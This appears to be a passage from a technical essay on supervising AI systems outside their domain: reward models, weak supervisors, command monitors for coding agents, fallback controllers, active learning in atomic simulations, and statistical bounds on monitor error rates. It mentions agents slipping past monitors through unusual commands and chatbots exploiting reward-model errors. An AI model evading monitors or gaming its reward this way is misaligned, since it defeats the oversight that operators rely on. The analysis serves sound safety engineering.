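The loss from holding a case depends on what happens to it later. If 800 new cases arrive every day, the reviewers will never reach most of the held ones, so the figure of 8 for holding a case has to include the loss from abandoning them. An operator who assumed a short delay would have set that figure too low.

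### Reward models, weak supervisors and monitors

For a reward model, the simplest response is to drop the flagged answer from training. Giving it a score of zero would not have the same effect. Only the gaps between scores have a meaning, so zero might be higher than most answers receive, and the chatbot would then learn to write more answers like the flagged one. (Lowering the score of an unfamiliar answer, as pessimistic methods do, is a penalty and not an abstention.)

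The drawback of dropping answers is that the chatbot learns nothing from them, good or bad, and may keep writing them. If the flagged share rises from 2% to 30% during training, the developers should stop the run and go back to an earlier version of the chatbot instead of dropping answers one at a time. This delays the product, but a bad reward can affect everything the chatbot writes afterwards.

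A weak supervisor can leave cases outside its domain unlabeled. Suppose it labels 10,000 solutions and mislabels 5% of the 8,000 inside its domain and 40% of the 2,000 outside it. If the student trains on all of them, 12% of its labels are wrong. Leaving the 2,000 unlabeled reduces that to 5%. But the unlabeled cases are not a random sample. If they are mostly hard problems, the student trains only on easy ones and may do worse on hard ones.

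Blanks also distort evaluations. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) allowed judges of images and text to answer "N/A", left those samples out of the scores and reported their share separately. On one type of deliberately damaged sample, two of the judges declined nearly half the time, while another rarely did. The share matters for reading the score because a judge that marks 800 of 1,000 answers and passes 80% of them would have passed between 64% and 84% of the full set, depending on the 200 it left blank.

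Every command either runs or doesn't, so a monitor can't leave a case undecided. Running unfamiliar commands by default lets an agent get past the monitor by doing something unusual, while holding them by default may stop ordinary work on a new project. The operator can often restrict a command instead of blocking it. For example, a program might run on a copy of the data with no network connection, where a mistake does little damage and a reviewer can examine the result.

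The agent can also continue with the rest of its task. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, counts an agent as validly abstaining if it blocks the problematic step and completes the safe ones. An operator can apply the same idea with an external monitor. If an agent has to update a report, run some tests and delete old records, the monitor can hold the deletion and let the other two steps go ahead, provided neither depends on it.

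### Falling back to a simpler controller

Engineers who build robots and vehicles sometimes pair a complex controller with a simple one whose behaviour they have verified. The complex controller operates the machine in normal conditions. When it approaches the edge of its domain, a switch gives control to the simple one, which may only slow the machine down and stop it.

The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent a crash. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If the switch takes half a second, the car covers another 15 metres, so the switch must start at least 90 metres before an obstacle. If it started at 50 metres, the car would crash even though the simple controller braked as designed.

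For a coding agent, the simple controller could be a short list of permitted commands, such as reading files and running existing tests. People can check a list like that completely. The monitor has to hold irreversible steps before they run, because restricting the agent after it has copied a password to another computer doesn't undo the copy.

This arrangement still relies on the switch to detect when the complex controller is failing. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that machine-learning systems may not detect when they are outside the conditions they were designed for, and that extra safeguards may not fully make up for this. A learned detector can also miss a new kind of case, just as the network trained on cats could hardly pick out dogs. A switch that uses simple measurements, such as speed or the number of files a command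 would delete, avoids part of this problem but will miss any danger those measurements don't reflect.

### Whether the fallback judge can judge the case

A case outside one judge's domain may be outside the next judge's domain too. Li and colleagues asked three models whether chatbot answers contained invented claims, without giving them any reference text to check against. Guessing would have been right half the time. JEV was right on 53.5% of answers and GPT-5.4 on 56%, although their average confidence was above 90%. Sending every case from JEV, the cheaper judge, to the more expensive GPT-5.4 would have raised accuracy by only 2.5 points, and a confidence threshold would have sent few of them.

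Even a much better fallback repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors but also made the other 15. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language models were poor at telling harmful from harmless answers after attacks designed to break a chatbot's safety training. A monitor that passes an attacked conversation to another language model may therefore only get a second unreliable judgment. Weak supervisors have a further problem, because the strongest model available may be the one they are supervising.

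People aren't a perfect fallback either. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements on each pair in a set. On average, 90.2% of people chose the majority's answer on pairs where the cascade gave a verdict, compared with 81.5% where it withheld one. A single reviewer would therefore disagree with the majority on almost one in five of the withheld pairs. Some of these pairs may be matters of taste with no right answer, but where there is one, the cases that are hard for the model seem to be harder for people too.

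Reviewers' errors can reverse the result of the capacity example. If reviewers are wrong on 10% of the flagged cases, each review costs 5 plus an average of 10 in errors, or 15 in total, compared with 8 for holding the case. Reviewing 300 cases and holding 500 then costs 8,500, while holding all 800 costs 6,400. Review costs less than holding only if the reviewers are wrong on fewer than 3% of the flagged cases. An operator can learn the reviewers' error rate only by testing them on such cases, just as *Columbia*'s managers would have had to ask what their heat-shield expert knew about carbon-carbon.

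### Safety and lost work

Holding a case prevents any harm the command would do, but it also delays the work. If an agent issues 1,000 commands a night and the domain check flags 5% of them, 50 holds of ten minutes each add up to more than eight hours of delay. Engineers may respond by loosening the threshold or approving commands without reading them, so that reviews still take time but no longer protect the operator.

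The right balance depends on the stakes, and *Removable Defects* argues that a system is badly built if its operator can't change the threshold when the stakes change. With a review cost of 5, an error cost of 100 gives an error-rate limit of 5%. If the agent can delete customer records and an error costs 10,000, the limit is 0.05%. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's error rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 error-free tests on the new kind of command. Few operators will have that many for a kind of command they have just encountered. Until they do, they have to review every such command or remove the agent's ability to run it, however confident the monitor is.

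## Extending the domain and keeping it current

When a reliable reviewer settles a case outside a supervisor's domain, the operator gains a labelled example of a new kind. With enough of these examples, developers can extend the domain by retraining the supervisor on some and testing it on others. Researchers who simulate atoms have automated this process, including the choice of which cases to label.

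### Retraining during an atomic simulation

A molecular dynamics simulation moves atoms in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and each step requires the force on every atom. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces, but they are so slow that researchers can usually simulate only hundreds of atoms for hundreds of picoseconds. A machine-learning potential is a fast model, fitted to such calculations, that predicts energy and forces from the atoms' positions.

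The atoms tend to move towards arrangements with low predicted energy. If the potential wrongly gives an impossible arrangement a low energy, the simulation will drift towards it, much as a chatbot in training drifts towards answers that its reward model overrates. In *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016) simulated lithium at its melting temperature with a potential trained on a fixed dataset. Atoms ended up impossibly close together about once every 15 picoseconds.

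Their remedy was active learning, in which a program chooses the cases that need labels. Novikov, Gubaev and colleagues (2020), in *The MLIP package*, describe a later version of the loop:

1. Run the simulation with the current potential, and compute an extrapolation grade $\gamma$ for each arrangement of atoms.
2. Save every arrangement whose grade is above a selection threshold, typically about 2.
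3. Stop the run if the grade reaches a stopping threshold, typically about 10.
4. Choose a varied subset of the saved arrangements and compute their energies and forces by quantum mechanics.
5. Add the results to the training data and retrain the potential.
6. Restart the simulation, and repeat until a run finishes without reaching the stopping threshold.

The 2016 version had a single threshold and retrained the potential during a run. Novikov and colleagues restart the run instead, so the potential stays the same throughout each run.

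### The extrapolation grade

In the simplest case, the potential describes an arrangement $x$ by $m$ numbers, $b(x)$, and predicts its energy as a weighted sum of them. The method picks $m$ training arrangements, called the active set, and puts their descriptions in the rows of a matrix $A$. It chooses them to make the determinant of $A$ as large as possible, which favours extreme and varied arrangements. For a new arrangement,

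$$(c_1, \ldots, c_m) = b(x)\,A^{-1}, \qquad \gamma(x) = \max_k |c_k|$$

The coefficients $c_k$ express the new arrangement as a combination of the active set. If the potential was fitted to the active set alone, its prediction is the same combination of known energies, $\sum_k c_k E(x_k)$. The method counts the prediction as interpolation when no coefficient exceeds 1 in absolute value. A coefficient of 10 would multiply any error in the corresponding known energy by ten.

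Podryabinkin and Shapeev illustrate the idea with a single position $x$ between −4 and 4. The true energy is $x^2 + x^3e^{-x^2/2}$, and the model has only $x^2$ and $x^3$ terms. Fitting it to typical positions gives $0.93x^2 + 0.21x^3$, with a typical error of 0.25. But at $x = -3$ this model predicts an energy of 2.7 when the true value is 8.7, and its predictions fall without limit as $x$ becomes more negative. A simulation would eventually escape in that direction. Fitting the model to the two most extreme positions, −4 and 4, gives roughly $x^2 + 0.0003x^3$. This model has a larger typical error, 0.46, but no false escape route within the range.

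The table gives grades for this second model, assuming that the same energy formula holds beyond 4.

| Position | Grade | True energy | Predicted energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 5.08 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 16.02 | 16.02 |
| 6 | 2.81 | 36.00 | 36.07 |
| 10 | 10.94 | 100.00 | 100.3 |

The largest error is at the position with the lowest grade. The grade depends only on where the reference points lie, and the model is too simple to follow the energy curve between them. Hodapp and Anciaux (2026) still use the grade in *AutoPot*, a program that automates the whole loop, but they warn that it doesn't necessarily measure the true error well. They treat grades up to 1 as interpolation, from 1 to 2 as accurate extrapolation, from 2 to 10 as still reliable, and above 10 as risky.

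The grade was more informative for real lithium. For 95% of arrangements, the force error (in electronvolts per ångström) was between 0.04 and 0.22 times the grade. This range is narrow enough to predict the error's order of magnitude from the grade, without a quantum-mechanical calculation.

### Errors and labels saved

Podryabinkin and Shapeev ran 100-picosecond lithium simulations at 300 kelvin with different thresholds:

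| Threshold | Quantum-mechanical calculations | Typical force error | Largest force error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,712 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 1.1 | 1,958 | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 873 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 397 | 0.016 | 0.31 |

A threshold of 11 saved almost 90% of the calculations and hardly changed the typical error, but it more than doubled the largest error. The recommended value is between 2 and 11. The largest error may matter more than the typical one for a monitor, because one missed command can do great damage.

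Choosing cases by grade also worked much better than choosing them on a schedule. In the simulations at the melting temperature, labelling every hundredth step raised the average time to failure from 15 to 150 picoseconds and took 1,500 extra calculations. When cases were chosen by grade, the simulation ran for half a microsecond without failing, over 3,000 times as long, and took about 50 extra calculations.

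Novikov and colleagues followed the loop from the start in a simulation of aluminium, with thresholds of 3 and 10. The training data began as ten arrangements from a short quantum-mechanical simulation. The first potential completed one step, the second completed four, and the 58th completed all 10,000, after the loop had added 225 arrangements to the training data. Over the same period, the average error on a separate validation set fell only from 13.5% to 12%, mostly because the researchers had used low-compute, noisy settings for the reference calculations. It was therefore almost impossible to tell from the average error that the potential had become usable.

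Extending a model's domain can make it worse on cases it already handled. A lithium potential trained on crystals at 300 kelvin had a force error of 0.016 on such crystals and 12.1 on liquid lithium at 900 kelvin. A second potential, trained on both, had an error of 0.062 on the liquid but 0.030 on the crystals, almost twice that of the first. A developer who retrains a supervisor on new cases should therefore repeat the old tests as well.

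### Neural network potentials

The most general potentials are now neural networks trained on up to hundreds of millions of arrangements. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potential Foundation Models* (2025), Bilbrey, Firoz and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) developed two measures of uncertainty for one of these networks, MACE-MP-0. Readout ensembling retrains only the final layers of several copies and measures how much the copies disagree, which reflects uncertainty in the model. The other method changes the final layer to predict an upper and a lower value, which reflects uncertainty in the training data.

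PNNL (2025) presents the work as a way to identify predictions outside a model's training and to decide where the model needs more data. But Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) report in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* that the upper and lower values have limited success in detecting unfamiliar arrangements. They also report that the ensembles detect some of these arrangements but systematically underestimate the errors. This may be because the copies share everything except their final layers.

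They instead combined eleven existing potentials with different designs. On more than a million test arrangements, disagreement among the eleven had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true force error. They then trained a small potential for tungsten, using an existing potential's predictions as labels where the eleven agreed and quantum-mechanical calculations where they didn't. It was about as accurate as a potential trained entirely on quantum-mechanical labels, but used only 4% as many of those labels. A panel of AI judges might save fewer labels, because language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

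### Fresh labels for reward models

The same loop can keep a reward model accurate while a chatbot trains against it. Developers collect preferences between the current chatbot's answers, retrain the reward model, and continue training the chatbot. The new preferences provide information about kinds of answer that were absent from the old data. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old labels, which cannot add this information.

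According to *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that periodic updates improve the trained chatbot. The 2026 paper, from Google DeepMind, describes a method that updates the chatbot and the reward model after every 64 preferences. The method also uses an ensemble to estimate where the reward model is uncertain, which helps to choose the pairs of answers for labelling. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it needed fewer than 20,000 preferences to match ordinary training on 200,000 preferences between the original model's answers.

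Asghari and colleagues also project that a million preferences would achieve what would otherwise take a billion, but they had only 200,000 training prompts, so that projection is an extrapolation. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulated all the human choices. Human raters would tire, disagree and miss things, and might do so more often as the answers improved.

Other results on choosing which examples to label are mixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat the results from standard data sets with as little as a sixth of the labels. But *Learn More with Less* found that classic active-learning methods did no better than random choice when models trained on problems with checkable answers, because a model's own uncertainty was not a good enough guide.

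Liu and colleagues' review of reinforcement learning from human feedback connects this choice to the statistical theory behind the extrapolation grade. If a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, a labelled pair adds

$$p(1-p)\,d\,d^T$$

to the information about the weights. Here $d$ is the difference between the two answers' features, and $p$ is the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer. For the same $d$, an even pair ($p = 0.5$) is about five times as informative as one with $p = 0.95$. Most reward models are deep networks, for which this formula is only a local approximation, and the review notes that nobody has fully studied how good such approximations are. The best pairs for the reward model may also differ from the best pairs for the chatbot. Melikidze and colleagues' own methods favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, because earlier work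 had found that chatbots learn well from them.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) follows the atomic loop closely, but one version runs at fixed intervals. Every few hundred training steps, an expert model grades fresh answers from the current chatbot, the developers fine-tune the reward model on those grades, and training continues from the same point. Results were similar for any reasonable interval. But because training continues from the same point, the chatbot keeps whatever it has already learned from bad scores. Novikov and colleagues restart the simulation for each new potential, and the equivalent for a chatbot would be returning to a version from before the scores went wrong.

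Retraining can also fail to correct a reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that a chatbot can exploit a reward model's errors and so produce training data that reinforce them. In their small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent real quality.

Suppose answers are best at 300 words, but a reward model can only learn to prefer longer answers or shorter ones. The first labels cover answers of 100 to 300 words, so the model learns to reward length, and the chatbot trained with it moves to 600-word answers. New labels on answers of 500 to 700 words then teach the reward model to prefer shorter answers, however short they get. Every label was correct, and the reward model ranked each newly labeled set of answers correctly.

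Gauthier and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that training treats the reward model as fixed. They derive a corrected reward for an answer $y$:

$$\tilde{r}(y) = r(y) + \langle \bar{g}, I(y) \rangle$$

$I(y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters if $y$ had slightly more weight in its next training set, and $\bar{g}$ is the direction of parameter change that would raise the chatbot's average score. If accurate labels would lower the score of an overrated answer and others like it, the second term is negative, so the chatbot receives less reward for that answer now. An approximate version of this correction prevented the collapse in tests with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

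### Live traffic and hard tasks

For a monitor, the new labels come from live traffic. The operator needs two separate samples. One contains the cases that a domain check flags, which are the most useful for retraining. The other is random, because an error rate measured only on unusual cases is a poor estimate of the rate across the whole workload.

A random sample contains few attacks. If one command in a thousand is harmful, 300 random commands will usually include none, so they can't show how often the monitor misses harmful ones. Finding 30 harmful commands would mean labeling about 30,000. Security staff can plant attacks instead, which takes much less labeling, but the result applies only to the kinds of attack they thought of.

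For a weak supervisor, developers need expert labels on tasks harder than those it has already passed. Liu and colleagues note in their review that a label's value also depends on who gives it, and some methods choose the annotator as well as the question. A number theorist's verdict on a number theory proof may be worth many from general raters.

### Oversight without a trusted reference

The atomic loop works because researchers can use quantum-mechanical calculations as a reference method, computing a trusted answer for almost any arrangement the simulation reaches. *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* notes that potentials inherit the errors of their reference method, and that their measured uncertainty is always relative to it. But the calculations don't become less reliable just because an arrangement is new to the potential.

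Human judgement often becomes less reliable on cases that are new to an AI supervisor. When software tests or a proof checker can determine whether an answer is correct, developers have a reference close to a quantum-mechanical calculation. For a long research report or a plan for a company, they may have only the judgements of experts who disagree.

Errors in the reference labels limit what any test can show. Suppose experts mislabel 5% of cases. A perfect supervisor would disagree with them on about 15 of 300, so the test could not show that its error rate is below 1%. If the supervisor makes the same mistakes as the experts, the test finds no errors, although 5% of its verdicts are wrong. Collecting more labels from the same experts solves neither problem. Developers can have several experts examine a small sample independently and in depth, but this won't reveal mistakes they all make.

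### How many labels a claim needs

If a supervisor's true error rate is $\epsilon$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ random cases is $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

$$\epsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

No errors in 300 cases therefore puts the error rate below about 1%, while 30 cases put it only below about 10%. A test that finds an error or two needs more cases to support the same claim:

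| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases if no errors | If one error | If two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |

The developer has to choose the number of cases in advance, since adding cases until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level. A small test will also fail many good supervisors. A supervisor with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without an error.

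The claim covers the average error rate over the whole sample. If 300 clean cases are spread evenly over eight topics, each topic has about 37, which is only enough to show that its error rate is below about 8%. A developer who wants to claim an error rate below 1% for every topic needs about 300 clean cases from each.

Reward models make far too many errors to get through a test without one, so developers need to know how precisely they can measure the models' accuracy. About 260 pairs are enough to measure an accuracy of 78% to within five percentage points. Detecting a change takes more pairs. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 78% to 73% between two tests, developers need about 1,200 pairs in each.

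### Why the bound lapses

These bounds apply only to the version of the supervisor that was tested and to the population the test cases came from. If 5% of the workload is now a new kind of case, the error rate on those cases is unknown and could be 100%. A bound of 1% on the old cases then guarantees only that the overall error rate is below about 6%.

Optimisation weakens the bound faster. Suppose a test shows that a reward model badly overrates fewer than 1% of a chatbot's answers. Best-of-16 sampling can make any kind of answer up to 16 times as common, so the bound rises to 16%. The invented quotations in the earlier example came close to this worst case, going from 1% of answers to 15%. With best-of-100, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything. Reinforcement learning has no such simple limit, because it can make an answer millions of times as likely.

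Retraining the supervisor also ends the guarantee, even if the workload stays the same. Developers can reuse the old test cases only if neither the retraining nor the choice between versions depended on them. If they add the failed cases to the training data and rerun the test, a perfect score may mean only that the supervisor has memorised the answers.

### When to test again

The 2008 version of NASA's modelling standard required developers to document a model's obsolescence criteria, the conditions that would make it out of date, along with an obsolescence date. The current handbook from NASA also places a use assessment before a model runs. An expiry clause for the coding-agent monitor described earlier might read as follows, again with invented figures:

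> These results apply to version 4 of the agent and expire on 31 March 2027. They expire sooner if anyone retrains the agent, gives it a new tool, or changes the monitor or its threshold. Each week, security staff label 100 random commands that the monitor passed. The results also expire if any of these commands proves harmful, or if the domain check flags more than 10% of a week's commands, compared with 2% in testing. After expiry, an engineer reviews every command until the new tests are complete.

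The clause lists events as well as measurements because measurements are slow to reveal a change. If 1% of passed commands became harmful, a week's sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including a harmful one. At 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%. But the developers know on the day they retrain the agent that its behaviour may have changed, so they can test the monitor before release.

How much the developers have to repeat depends on what the monitor reads. For a classifier that reads only users' prompts, they only need to check whether any of the correct labels have changed. For a probe, they can usually run the same labelled prompts through the new version to get fresh activations, so they need few new labels. A monitor that reads the chain of thought needs new transcripts, and someone has to establish independently what the agent did in each one. For example, labels from before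 Google accidentally penalized written reasoning would not have revealed the penalty's effect.

The date covers changes that the operator gets no notice of, such as a new method of attack or a new president of South Africa. An operator can set it according to how many cases staff can label. If they can label 1,200 a year and each full test takes 300, they can run four tests a year. An agent with a new version every two months would need six, so the operator must find more reviewers, accept a weaker claim or release fewer versions.
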